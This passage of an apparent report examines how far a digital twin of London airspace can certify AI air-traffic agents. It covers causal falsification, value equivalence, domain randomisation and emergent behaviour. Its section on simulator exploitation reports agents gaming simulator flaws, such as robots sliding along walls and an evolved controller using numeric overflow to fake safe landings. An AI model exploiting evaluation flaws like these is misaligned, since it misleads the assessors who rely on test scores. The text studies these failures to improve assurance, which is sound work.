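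Choosing a simulator by its average accuracy can even mean choosing the wrong one. Dann and colleagues fitted simulators of five standard control tasks to data with few examples from the difficult regions, such as a robot's feet hitting the ground. They compared this ordinary method with one that repeatedly collects extra data where the simulator is worst. For the pendulum, the second method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076, but in the region where the motion was hardest to predict, it cut the error from 0.178 to 0.081. An auditor who compared only average errors would have chosen the simulator fitted by the ordinary method.

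In a separate test, agents were trained entirely inside learned simulators and then moved to the environment each simulator was meant to copy. Agents from the ordinary simulators failed in three of four tasks, while agents from the other method came close to the best possible score in all four. The target environments were also simulations, so the experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in a physical system.

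### Why the controller chose that instruction

Checking each action separately does not solve the whole problem, because controllers had reasons for their choices. Suppose half of the aircraft in the example are light and manage the steep descent 99% of the time, while the heavy half manage it 41% of the time, which gives the true overall rate of 70%. Controllers can often guess which aircraft are light from the airline, the route or something the pilot says. If they give action B only to those aircraft, the records will show a 99% success rate for B. A twin that predicts 99% will match the records perfectly, and even an audit of B alone will find no error. But an agent that lacks the controllers' clues and gives B to every aircraft will succeed only 70% of the time.

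Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that something unrecorded influences both the choice of action and its outcome. More data of the same kind would only make the misleading 99% figure more precise.

It is unclear how serious confounding is in airspace. It is probably milder than in a hospital, because controllers work mainly from radar, flight plans and agreed procedures, all of which are in the NATS archive. Some confounding probably remains, because the twin lacks data on each aircraft's weight, and the data sources that Pepper and colleagues list do not include what pilots said on the radio.

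Hidden factors also undermine the simulation lemma, which assumes that the twin has one fixed error for each state and action. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026), the transition error under a fixed policy depends on how far the simulator's mix of hidden factors differs from the real mix behind the same observed state. A new policy can change the real mix, and therefore the error. For example, controllers might keep heavy aircraft low in busy periods, so that most aircraft recorded at 37,000 feet are light. An agent that lets every aircraft climb would put more heavy aircraft at that level. The twin's predictions for aircraft told to descend from 37,000 feet would then become less accurate, even though the twin had not changed.

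The records also reflect the old policy when developers select scenarios by their outcome. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives an example about simulated users of an AI assistant. Users make two kinds of request equally often. Under the old assistant, the first kind always succeeds and the second succeeds half the time, so two-thirds of successful conversations begin with the first kind. A simulator trained on those conversations will reproduce this proportion whenever a developer asks it for successful ones. A stricter new assistant succeeds with half of the first kind and a tenth of the second, so the right proportion for that assistant is five-sixths. The simulator is therefore wrong about the new assistant even though it matches the old data perfectly. A traffic generator could make the same error if asked for busy half-hours that ended without a conflict, because whether a half-hour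 ends that way depends partly on who was controlling the traffic.

### What records can prove about a twin

In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues argue that records alone cannot certify a twin's predictions about interventions. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real outcomes would if someone took those actions. A twin can meet this definition without correctly predicting any single case.

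Their argument rests on a well-known result in causal inference. When a controller chose A for a flight, nobody saw what B would have done. B might have succeeded for every such flight, or failed for every one. The records would be the same in either case, however many there are, but the twin's predictions about B can't be right in both cases. A test that uses only the records therefore can't show that the twin is right about B.

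Extra assumptions can make certification possible. The usual one is that decision-makers acted only on recorded information and on chance unrelated to the outcome. A randomised trial ensures this by choosing the action at random. The assumption also holds if the recorded history and the chosen action fully determine what happens next, as in some engineering problems. They don't fully determine how an aircraft descends, so the London twin simulates descents with random variation.

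Cornish and colleagues propose trying to prove the twin wrong. To test the twin's average result for a sequence of actions, an assessor uses the recorded outcomes where the decision-makers took those actions. For all other cases, the assessor assumes the worst possible outcome, calculates the average, and then repeats the calculation assuming the best. The true average must lie between the two results. If the twin's average falls outside this interval by more than chance would explain, the twin is wrong, and hidden reasons behind the recorded decisions cannot explain the discrepancy.

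The width of the interval, as a fraction of the possible range, equals the share of cases in which the decision-makers chose a different action. In the two-action example, suppose A succeeded in 95% of its recorded uses. Its true success rate must then lie between 94.9% and about 95.0%, which is a demanding test for the twin. For B, the interval runs from about 0.1% to almost 100%, so the test would never detect that the twin's prediction of 99% is false. The method therefore becomes weaker as the agent departs from what controllers usually did. Assessors can partly overcome this by examining situations in which controllers often chose B. Cornish and colleagues extend the older form of the test so that it can account for what happened between actions.

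They applied the method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis from a Boston hospital. The actions were hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, over the first four hours of care. The researchers used 5% of the patients to choose which hypotheses to test, then tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities on the rest, correcting for the number of tests.

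The tests found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities. The results for four of them were:

| Quantity | Hypotheses rejected | Hypotheses tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 | 94 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 | 94 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 | 94 |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 |

The results also gave the developers specific errors to fix, because Pulse consistently produced chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low, and sodium and glucose levels that were too high. The older form of the test found far fewer errors, with only one rejection for chloride and none for potassium. Where a quantity had no rejections, the study shows only that these tests found no error.

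Directly comparing simulated and recorded averages would have misled the researchers. In one pair of cases involving blood bicarbonate, the test proved the twin wrong only in the case where the simulated average was closer to the records. The published error table for the London twin is a direct comparison of this kind.

The method assumes that the real system will behave after deployment as it did in the records, so a change in procedures or in the fleet could make its result out of date. The researchers also describe their way of dividing patients into groups as ad hoc.

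### A twin that is right for some agents

Since nobody can build a twin that is exact for every agent, its builders could aim for a smaller set. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this idea precise. Reinforcement learning usually judges an action by a Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets. In symbols, the requirement is

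E_twin[r + g·v(s′)] = E_real[r + g·v(s′)]

for every state, every policy π in the chosen set and every value function v in the other set. Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and each average is over the actions that π might take.

Such a model can be wrong about everything else. For example, the London twin simplifies how it handles instructions to exceed a given speed, which makes no difference to agents that never give them. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the freedom to leave out irrelevant detail as the principle's main advantage over classical model-building. Dann and colleagues go further. They say the ideal of a digital twin is to copy a system so closely that an observer couldn't tell the difference, and they argue that this is an inefficient goal when the model has limited capacity.

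The requirement becomes stricter as the sets of policies and functions grow. If they contain every policy and every function, the twin must match reality exactly. With sets of intermediate size, value equivalence offers a compromise between separate and joint assurance. A certificate could cover a described family of agents, such as those that give only instructions controllers often gave in similar traffic. Each new agent would then need a check that it belongs to the family. This check is difficult for a learned agent because its developers don't know in advance what it will do in every situation. Retraining could also take the agent outside the family.

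### Data from the agent's own decisions

One remedy is to let the agent act, record what happens and refit the twin. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show why this helps. They first analyse the usual method, in which engineers fit a model once and then find the best policy for it. Their limit on how badly this policy can do includes a mismatch factor, which measures how much more often a situation arises under the policy than in the data. Engineers cannot know this factor beforehand, because the policy depends on the model they are about to fit. If the data came from an earlier controller, the factor can be arbitrarily large.

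Their alternative works in rounds. In each round the engineers find a policy for the current model, then collect half of the new data by running that policy in the real system and half from another source, such as an expert's flying. They then refit the model to all the data so far. After enough rounds, the guarantee no longer contains the mismatch factor for the agent's own policy. Either the engineers obtain a good policy, or they learn that no model of the kind they are using can fit the data. But the second source still has to cover what a good policy would do, and the engineers have to choose that source before they know the policy.

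The authors tested the method on a simulated helicopter. Learning to hover took 100 new measurements in each of 50 rounds, or in each of 100 rounds when the controls responded with a delay. A harder manoeuvre, circling a point with the nose towards it, took 500 measurements in each of 100 rounds. Refitting worked with every source of extra data they tried, but in each hovering test the one-off method worked with only one source.

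The amount of data was small, since 5,000 measurements at 20 a second take just over four minutes of hovering. Collecting it is dangerous because the early rounds use policies that engineers derived from a poor model. Before any refitting, the controller could not perform the circling manoeuvre at all. When the simulated helicopter strayed too far from its hovering position during training, the researchers stopped the run, but with a real aircraft somebody would have to recover from the situation. The equivalent in airspace would be to let an unproven agent direct passenger flights to find out where the twin is wrong. A human controller could intervene, but each intervention would cut off the data just as the agent entered unfamiliar situations.

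Refitting also changes what an assessor has to approve. Each round produces a new version of the twin, fitted partly to one agent's behaviour, and the guarantee applies to agents that emerge from this process. A different agent would need its own rounds of refitting. Refitting can therefore make a twin accurate for a given agent, but the twin can then no longer be assured separately from that agent.

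Companies can test this in real operations when mistakes would only cost money. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied two deployments of automated ordering policies at a major retailer, one covering about 20,000 products for a year and the other about 100,000 products for three months. Their simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates how stock would have changed under different orders. Its results were closer to real outcomes for products that had run under the new policy than for those that had run under the old one. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a simulator's measured accuracy depends on the policy. They add that some of the difference is expected, because for products under the old policy they were comparing the simulated effects of the new policy with the real effects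 of the old one.

In the first deployment, the researchers assigned products to the new policy at random, so they could also check whether replaying recorded data was justified. Demand and delivery times differed slightly between the two groups, which suggests that the new policy had a small effect on both, although the simulator treats them as fixed. The London twin replays traffic outside the simulated sector, which similarly assumes that the agent's actions don't affect that traffic.

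The same study also contains the best evidence that an imperfect simulation of a new policy can be more useful than accurate records of earlier ones. The retailer needed to forecast how much stock would arrive at its warehouses under the new policy. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on simulated results of that policy and another on real records from earlier policies. The model trained on simulation was more accurate at every time horizon, with an average percentage error 1.2 to 3.1 points lower in the first deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 points lower in the second. Correcting the forecasts with early real results reduced some of the errors further, by up to 2.5 points.

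An air traffic service could not collect such corrections as easily. The shadow trial that Project Bluebird planned would show which instructions an agent would give in real traffic, and so which of the twin's errors are likely to affect it. But the aircraft would follow the human controller's instructions, so the trial would not show how they respond to the agent's instructions when the two differ.

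## Do agents come to depend on the twin's errors?

Agents can come to depend on a twin's errors, and experiments with real robots show that some have. An agent may encounter these errors by chance because it acts differently from the controllers in the records. Training makes this more likely, because a learning algorithm keeps whatever raises the score, including habits that work only because the simulation is wrong. This is called simulator exploitation. Choosing the agent with the highest score in the twin also favours agents whose performance the twin overestimates, even if none was trained there. If an agent plans with the same predictor that moves the simulated aircraft, its plans will share the twin's prediction errors, so a test in the twin will not reveal them.

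### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) measured how well agents' scores in a simulator predicted their scores on a real robot. The simulator was Habitat, which a research competition had used earlier that year to compare navigation agents. Each agent was given the distance and direction to a point and had to drive there, stopping within 20 centimetres of it.

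The researchers arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. They tested nine agents that had not been trained in this room and that differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used to train them. Each agent made the same five trips through each layout, three times on the robot and three times in the virtual copy, for a total of 810 runs. The 405 runs on the robot took 40.5 hours.

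The team recorded each agent's success rate and an efficiency score, which gives a successful trip more credit the closer it is in length to the shortest route. They calculated the correlation between simulated and real results across the nine agents. A correlation of 1 means that real results rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means no linear relation.

With settings close to those of the competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in the simulator, while their real success rates varied widely. The researchers looked for the cause and found that a simulated robot that drove into a wall would slide along it, whereas the real robot has bump sensors and stops on contact. Some agents had learned to drive into obstacles and slide around them. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line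 between its start and end, even where the line cut through a wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route.

The team then tried Habitat with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The simulator predicted reality best with sliding off and no random error:

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|
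| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by efficiency, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers chose the settings using the same nine agents and room that they used to measure the result, so other agents or a different room would probably give a lower figure. With only nine agents, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

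Learned exploitation can explain only part of the gap, because only three of the nine agents had been trained with sliding on. Switching it off in the virtual room lowered the average efficiency score of those three by 0.20 and that of the other six by 0.13. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the falls were 0.27 and 0.17. Sliding therefore raised the scores even of agents that had never trained with it, presumably because it let them keep moving after accidental collisions. The agents that had trained with it lost more, as expected if they had learned to rely on it. But they had also trained without random movement errors, so training with sliding may not explain the whole difference.

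#### Why a realism check would have missed it

An ordinary check of Habitat would have compared its images with photographs and its simulated movements with the real robot's. Sliding happens only in a collision, and a careful driver seldom collides, so sliding would have added very little to the average error. Many simulators and game engines deliberately let objects slide along walls because this makes them smoother for a person to control, so the sliding wasn't a programming mistake.

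A reviewer who read the collision code could have listed sliding as one of many differences from reality, but would have had no reason to rank it first based on realism alone. Sliding mattered most because of how the agents used it.

A realism check could even have misled developers about the random movement errors. The researchers took these errors from motion-capture measurements of the same type of robot, so including them seemed more realistic than leaving them out. Yet the simulator predicted real results best without them. Kadian and colleagues suggest that the measured errors may not have matched conditions in their room. They conclude that developers should judge a simulator mainly by whether it predicts which agent will do better in reality. A later navigation study, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), switched sliding off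 because of their findings.

### When the agent's design changes the error

Researchers knew of such exploits long before this experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from people who evolve programs and designs on computers by repeatedly copying the best performers with random changes. In 1997, one researcher tried to evolve software that would brake an aircraft landing on a carrier without putting too much strain on the aircraft or the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no strain.

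In another case, a team evolved the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by updating the physics less often for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between updates. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and the robots used these pushes to drift quickly across the ground. The simulator's error depended on the robot's body, so it could not have been measured once, separately from the robots, and then applied to all of them.

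These stories do not show how common exploitation is. The editors chose them from 90 submissions because they were striking, and nobody submitted experiments in which nothing odd happened.

Pepper and colleagues evidently expect the problem, since they designed their twin's reward signals for reinforcement learning partly for "robustness to exploitation". They report no test of how well these signals work. The published grades aren't evidence of this either, because neither Hawk nor Falcon learned its policy by trial and reward.

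An exploit in airspace might look harmless. Suppose the simulated pilots accept a new instruction every six seconds. A learned agent might then steer each aircraft with a stream of tiny corrections, which would keep traffic well separated in the twin. Real pilots could not keep up, and the radio channel would be full. Tests on recorded flights would not reveal the flaw, because no human controller issues instructions this often. The twin's metrics include the number of clearances an agent issues, so an assessor would probably notice this habit, but an exploit that no existing metric measures would be harder to find.

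### The highest score is probably too high

Imagine 100 agents that would each succeed in 90% of real tasks. The twin misjudges every agent slightly, because it is a little too kind to some agents' habits and a little too harsh on others'. These errors average zero across agents and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, so most scores lie between 0.86 and 0.94. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about

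0.90 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.95.

The agent that scores highest in the twin still has a real success rate of 0.90, so it will fail twice as often as the twin predicts. An auditor who compared the twin with reality for all 100 agents would correctly report that the twin's predictions were right on average. But developers will deploy the highest-scoring agent, and the twin's prediction for that agent is probably too high.

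Testing the winning agent again may not help. If it scored well because of a lucky set of scenarios, fresh scenarios would bring its score back to about 0.90. But in this example the twin's errors consistently favor the agent's habits, so the agent would still score about 0.95 however many hours of simulated traffic it handled.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect simulation optimisation bias. In their version, a developer is unsure about physical quantities such as friction and draws n possible sets of values at random. Let Ĵ(θ) be the average score of policy θ over those n simulators, and J(θ) its expected score over all the possible ones. The bias is

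E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ),

where each maximum is over all policies. It can never be negative. In any one set of draws, the winner scores at least as well as the policy that is truly best. On average, then, the winner's score is at least the average score of the truly best policy, which is max J(θ). The same paper proves that the winner's expected score never rises as n grows, so the overstatement tends to shrink when developers use more simulators.

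Choosing the best performer still makes sense if the agents really differ. If their true success rates also had a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner would score about 0.97 and have a true success rate of about 0.935, so half of its lead would be real.

Selection alone is a fairly weak argument for joint assurance. An assessor who knew how many agents had competed, and how much the twin's error varied between them, could subtract the expected overstatement. With five agents instead of 100, it would be about 0.023. But to learn how much the error varies, somebody has to compare simulated and real results for several agents, as Kadian and colleagues did. The number of competitors is also hard to determine, because each of Project Bluebird's five mature agents presumably replaced earlier versions, and a learning algorithm tries a vast number of policies before it settles on one.

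### Planning with the twin's own predictor

An agent needs to predict where aircraft will go before it can decide what to tell them. In the London twin, it can plan with the twin's own most likely trajectories, which Pepper and colleagues offer as an alternative to BADA. These fit local traffic better than BADA does, but planning with them makes the agent's task easier in the twin than with real traffic.

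Let p be the predictor's most likely height for an aircraft at some moment, and m the average height of real aircraft in the same situation. The predictor's systematic error is p − m. In the twin, the simulated aircraft will be at roughly p, plus or minus some random variation, so an agent that plans with p is wrong only by that variation, and the test doesn't reveal the systematic error. A real aircraft will be at m, plus or minus some variation, so the agent's plan is wrong by p − m as well as by that variation.

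Suppose one airline's aircraft descend 300 feet per minute more slowly than the twin predicts. An agent plans for one of them to descend for two minutes and then pass 1,400 feet below another flight. In the twin, the gap will be 1,400 feet every time, apart from random variation. In reality, the aircraft will be 600 feet higher, so the gap will be only 800 feet, less than the required 1,000. A longer test in the twin would only make the assessor more confident in the plan.

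Tests of the predictor on recorded flights could reveal such an error, at least for instructions that controllers often gave, so separate checks have some use here. But whoever assesses the agent has to know that the agent and the twin share the predictor, and then check that the agent's safety margins are wide enough for the error. Neither certificate would normally cover this, because an error that is acceptable in a training environment may be too large in a planning tool.

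It is unclear whether any of the Bluebird agents plan this way. Pepper and colleagues say that agents can use the twin's predictor, but they don't say which one Hawk and Falcon used in their trials. Those trials took place in the training sector, where a copy of the college simulator's predictor moves the aircraft. If the agents planned with BADA or the London predictor, they would have had to handle some mismatch between their plans and the simulated traffic. If they planned with the college copy, there would have been almost no mismatch, because that predictor has no random variation.

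The twin already avoids this problem for wind by hiding the true wind from agents. Developers could do the same for aircraft performance by simulating aircraft with drag and speed curves that differ slightly from the ones the agent uses. An agent that passed with many such variations would be less likely to depend on the predictor being right. Developers could also test the agent in a second, independently built simulator.

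### Randomising the simulator

In domain randomisation, the developer changes simulated quantities such as mass, friction or delay from run to run during training, so that the agent cannot rely on exact values. Liu and David cite a robotic hand that worked in physical form after OpenAI trained it with randomised object sizes, masses and friction.

Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two laboratory machines. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agents learned entirely in simulation. An agent trained on a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in that simulator. On the real machines, it failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. The agents trained on randomised simulators succeeded in most cases.

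The researchers also wanted to estimate, without real data, how well an agent would transfer. Their algorithm trains a candidate agent on one random set of simulators, then trains several rival agents on fresh sets and measures how much better each rival does than the candidate on the rival's own set. If the likely difference is too large, the algorithm starts again with more simulators. When it stops, the developer has an approximate limit on the score the candidate would lose in a new simulator drawn from the same range.

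This limit does not apply to a real machine outside the range, and the researchers write that no current method could estimate transfer to such a machine. The real pole may be an example. Every agent had more trouble with it than with the real ball, which the team blames on effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. No value of friction in the simulator would reproduce a worn gear. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) similarly analyses the method as learning the best policy for a family of equally likely worlds. A policy can be the best on average over these worlds and still do badly in one of them.

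Randomisation is the strongest reply to the case for joint assurance. If an agent performs well across a wide range of simulators, and separate evidence shows that reality lies within that range, the two findings can be combined without testing that agent in one exact version of the twin. Small updates to the twin would also matter less. The second finding is the weaker one, because developers can vary only the features they have thought of. In Habitat, randomising friction or lighting would not have stopped agents from learning to slide.

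The London twin already randomises aircraft performance. Pepper and colleagues explain that agents trained on identical, noise-free trajectories may learn those exact trajectories and then do poorly in real traffic. But the variation in their twin represents differences between real flights, and the model that generates it may be wrong. If real descents are slower on average than simulated ones, drawing more simulated descents will not correct the error. To protect an agent against errors in the twin, developers would also have to vary the average curves and things like pilots' response times by more than the records suggest.

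### Several models, penalties and held-out tests

Developers can also train an agent on several models and give extra weight to those in which it does worst. Muratore and colleagues tested such a method, and it too transferred to the real machines in most cases. In simulation, it performed somewhat worse under normal conditions but better under difficult ones, such as low friction. A more aggressive version trains a second agent to disturb the first. Liu and David report that this helps agents cope with changes in mass and friction, but Muratore and colleagues warn that a second agent without limits can make the task impossible, so the first learns nothing.

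Developers can also lower the reward wherever the twin's predictions are uncertain. If several models fitted to the same records give predictions for an action that differ by u, the developer can train the agent on the reward r − k·u, where k sets how cautious the agent should be. This should discourage the agent from taking actions that the records hardly cover. Liu and David describe a related safeguard for a robot that learned kitchen tasks from demonstrations, which prevents it from acting in states it does not recognise.

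The penalty works only if disagreement between models is a good sign of error. If controllers gave the steep descent only to light aircraft, as in the earlier example, several models fitted to the records would all predict the same misleading success rate. The penalty would be near zero and would not steer the agent away from the steep descent. So penalties reduce exploitation where data are scarce, but not where data are plentiful but misleading.

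Testing on held-out scenarios is the most familiar safeguard, but it is the least relevant to this problem. None of the nine agents had trained in the room that Kadian and colleagues scanned, but the simulator still let robots slide along walls there, and the simulated success rates were a poor guide to the real ones.

### Learned world models as test benches

Recent work has moved from simulators that engineers program to learned world models, which are trained on recordings to predict what will happen next. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested one at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They started with Veo 2, a text-to-video model, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given a camera image and the robot's planned movements, the resulting model generates video of what the robot's four cameras would see. The agent then reacts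 to the generated video, so the test runs in a closed loop.

The team tested eight versions of an agent that controls a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting fruit in a box. They compared each version's success in simulation with its success in the real world, using more than 1,600 real trials. In ordinary conditions, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

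The researchers then made the scenes unfamiliar by using image-editing software to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the best version of the agent, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The researchers also measured ranking errors. For each condition, they found the largest real difference in success between it and any condition that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The simulator correctly predicted that new objects would reduce success the most and soft toys the least. Both figures are less precise than they look because they come from only a handful of conditions.

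The team also used the simulator to find dangerous behaviour that would have been risky to look for with real people. The simulated robot touched a human hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also closed a laptop, as instructed, with scissors still inside. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props.

Most of the failures involved the physics of contact. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Small objects were especially difficult. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge whether the robot had succeeded. A conflict between two aircraft can take many minutes to develop, so a learned model of traffic would have to stay accurate for much longer.

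This evidence supports testing agents in an imperfect simulator more strongly than it supports certifying them there. To choose between two agents, a developer only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. Certification usually also requires accurate success rates, because an assessor has to show that an agent succeeds more often than some threshold. A simulator could overstate every agent's success rate by ten percentage points and still correlate perfectly with real results. The Veo simulator understated success, which is a safer error for certification, though it would still lead an assessor to reject some good agents.

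The eight versions of the agent had also learned from real demonstrations in which people steered the robots, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's flaws. The agents in Habitat, by contrast, were trained and tested in the same simulator. Choromanski and colleagues therefore show that a world model can be a useful test for agents trained elsewhere. If developers trained agents inside it, they would have to repeat the real trials, because an agent could then learn to make useful objects appear from nowhere.

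## What is emergent behaviour, and how can two sound components produce it?

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the coupled system that checks on its separate components did not reveal. The failures described so far began with an error in the twin or simulator, such as a virtual robot that slides along walls, but emergent behaviour can arise without such an error. In the most worrying case, the agent and the twin each meet their own specification but together violate the specification for the whole system. This can happen when each component's output affects the other's input, because a test of one component usually holds the other fixed or leaves it out.

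Keane and colleagues word this more strongly, writing that there could be emergent behaviour which "cannot be anticipated from assuring the individual components". If the component checks merely missed the behaviour, separate assurance might need only better checks. But if no check on a component could have caught it, an assessor would have to examine every pair of components.

### A correction that arrives one cycle late

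The following toy example is far simpler than any real agent. An agent tries to keep an aircraft on the centreline of its route. Every six-second radar cycle it measures the deviation x, in feet, and orders a correction of 1.5x in the opposite direction. If the correction takes effect at once, the next deviation is

x_next = x − 1.5x = −0.5x.

The aircraft overshoots the centreline each time, but the deviation halves, so it soon disappears.

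Now suppose that the link between the agent and the twin holds each correction for one cycle. The correction that takes effect now is based on the previous deviation:

x_next = x − 1.5·x_previous.

If a gust pushes an aircraft 100 feet off a centreline it had been following exactly, the deviations in feet are:

| Radar cycle | Without delay | With a one-cycle delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
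| 3 | −12.5 | −200 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 363 |
| 9 | −0.2 | −594 |

If the deviation is multiplied by some number r each cycle, then r² = r − 1.5. The two solutions are complex numbers, so the deviation oscillates. They are equal in size and their product is 1.5, so each has size √1.5, or about 1.22. The swings therefore grow by about 22% a cycle on average, and more than sevenfold in a minute.

Three groups tested the parts separately, and all three reports would be correct. The agent passed its developers' tests in a simulator that applies corrections immediately. Engineers testing the link found that every message arrived intact and within one radar cycle, the latency Keane and colleagues consider ideal. Other assessors replayed recorded instructions through the trajectory predictor and compared the results with radar tracks. They saw no oscillation either, because recorded instructions do not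 change when the simulated aircraft drifts.

Raising the agent's pass mark might not solve the problem. Without a delay, the best agent corrects by exactly x and removes the deviation in one cycle. With the delay, the same agent produces deviations of 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, repeating forever. A learning algorithm trained without the delay would therefore move towards a policy that never settles once the delay is present. A more cautious agent that corrects by 0.5x would settle with or without the delay, but it would score worse in the test without it.

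Running the agent and the link together for a few minutes would expose the fault, as would a short calculation by an engineer who knew both the size of the correction and the delay. The example shows that accurate tests of each component can miss a failure that occurs only when the components run together, but it is not evidence that any Bluebird agent behaves this way.

### Faults that look similar

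Other faults can also appear for the first time when two components meet. Small changes to the toy example show how they differ from emergent behaviour:

| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Component defect | The specification calls for a correction of 1.5x, but the agent's code orders 15x. | A test of the agent alone |
| Interface bug | The agent sends a correction in metres and the twin reads it as feet. | A single test message |
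| Incomplete specification | Neither document says what happens if two corrections arrive in the same cycle. | Reading the two specifications side by side |
| Emergent behaviour | Every message is correct and on time, but the deviation grows. | Running or analysing the loop over several cycles |

A sceptic could object that the last two rows are the same, and that a fault is called "emergent" only because nobody wrote the requirement that would have caught it. After the oscillation, anyone could require the agent to keep aircraft on course even when corrections arrive six seconds late. The agent would then fail its own test, and the fault would become an ordinary component defect.

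This objection is largely right. Whether the oscillation counts as emergent depends on which checks someone ran, so the word does not name a special kind of cause. The objection also weakens the claim that component checks "cannot" anticipate such behaviour, because a test that delays the corrections is still a test of the agent alone.

But somebody has to know that the requirement is needed. Whether a correction is safe depends on both its size and the delay, so neither team could find its limit by studying only its own component. For one agent and one link, the two teams could meet and agree on the limits. But the London twin is meant to serve even agents that nobody has designed yet, so its builders would have to choose limits for all of them in advance. "Emergent" is still a useful word for failures where the missing requirement is about how the components combine.

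### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers have a different test for emergence, based on what it takes to derive a behaviour. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers systems whose parts follow known rules. He calls a large-scale feature of such a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from those rules and outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. The outside conditions include the starting state and any chance events.

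His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a square block of four living cells, which never changes. But a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows, throws off smaller moving patterns and settles after 1,103 steps in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to learn how the R pentomino would behave was to run the game. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle, because people can build a universal computer inside the game.

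By Bedau's test, the toy oscillation is not weakly emergent, because the equation for r gives its growth rate without simulation. The exact arrangement of 30 aircraft after an agent has directed them for an hour may well be weakly emergent, even if every aircraft stays safely separated. An assessor therefore can't use the test to decide whether a pair is dangerous, but can use it to judge when a missing requirement would be hard to find by calculation.

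Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that a whole has a direct causal influence on its parts that does not come from the parts' own activity. Bedau, who takes this version from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, calls it "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few scientific papers, most about 25 years old. A twin and an agent give no reason to accept it, because both are programs and each step follows from their code, their inputs and any random numbers they draw. If strong emergence did occur, even perfect knowledge of the components would not be enough to predict how the pair behaves.

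Some philosophers think that weak emergence describes only the limits of what people know. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* attributes this objection to Wilson, and quotes Epstein's complaint that the idea is an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between small and large scales. Bedau insists that weak emergence is objective, because even an ideal calculator would have to simulate the system, though it could do so faster. The dispute makes little practical difference to an assessor, who has to run the system either way.

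Weakly emergent behaviour can still be regular enough to measure. Bedau points out that nobody can generally tell by inspection whether a random Life pattern will soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid. But researchers can accurately measure how often this happens by running many random patterns. Similarly, an assessor could run an agent in the twin on thousands of scenarios and estimate how often it loses separation. The estimate would apply to that agent in that version of the twin, so it would be evidence for joint assurance.

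### Leveson's argument and the reductionist reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that assessing parts separately is the wrong way to establish safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she writes that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". *System safety engineering* (2014) explains her view that technical failures rarely come from a single broken part, and usually come from several events and from interactions that nobody intended.

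Her argument depends on the difference between reliability and safety. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable harm. Specifications can rest on wrong assumptions about the surroundings, and software that follows one of these perfectly will repeat the same mistake every time. In the toy example, the agent and the link are both completely reliable. A backup copy of the agent would not help, because it would order the same corrections. A link that never lost a message would not help either if it had the same delay.

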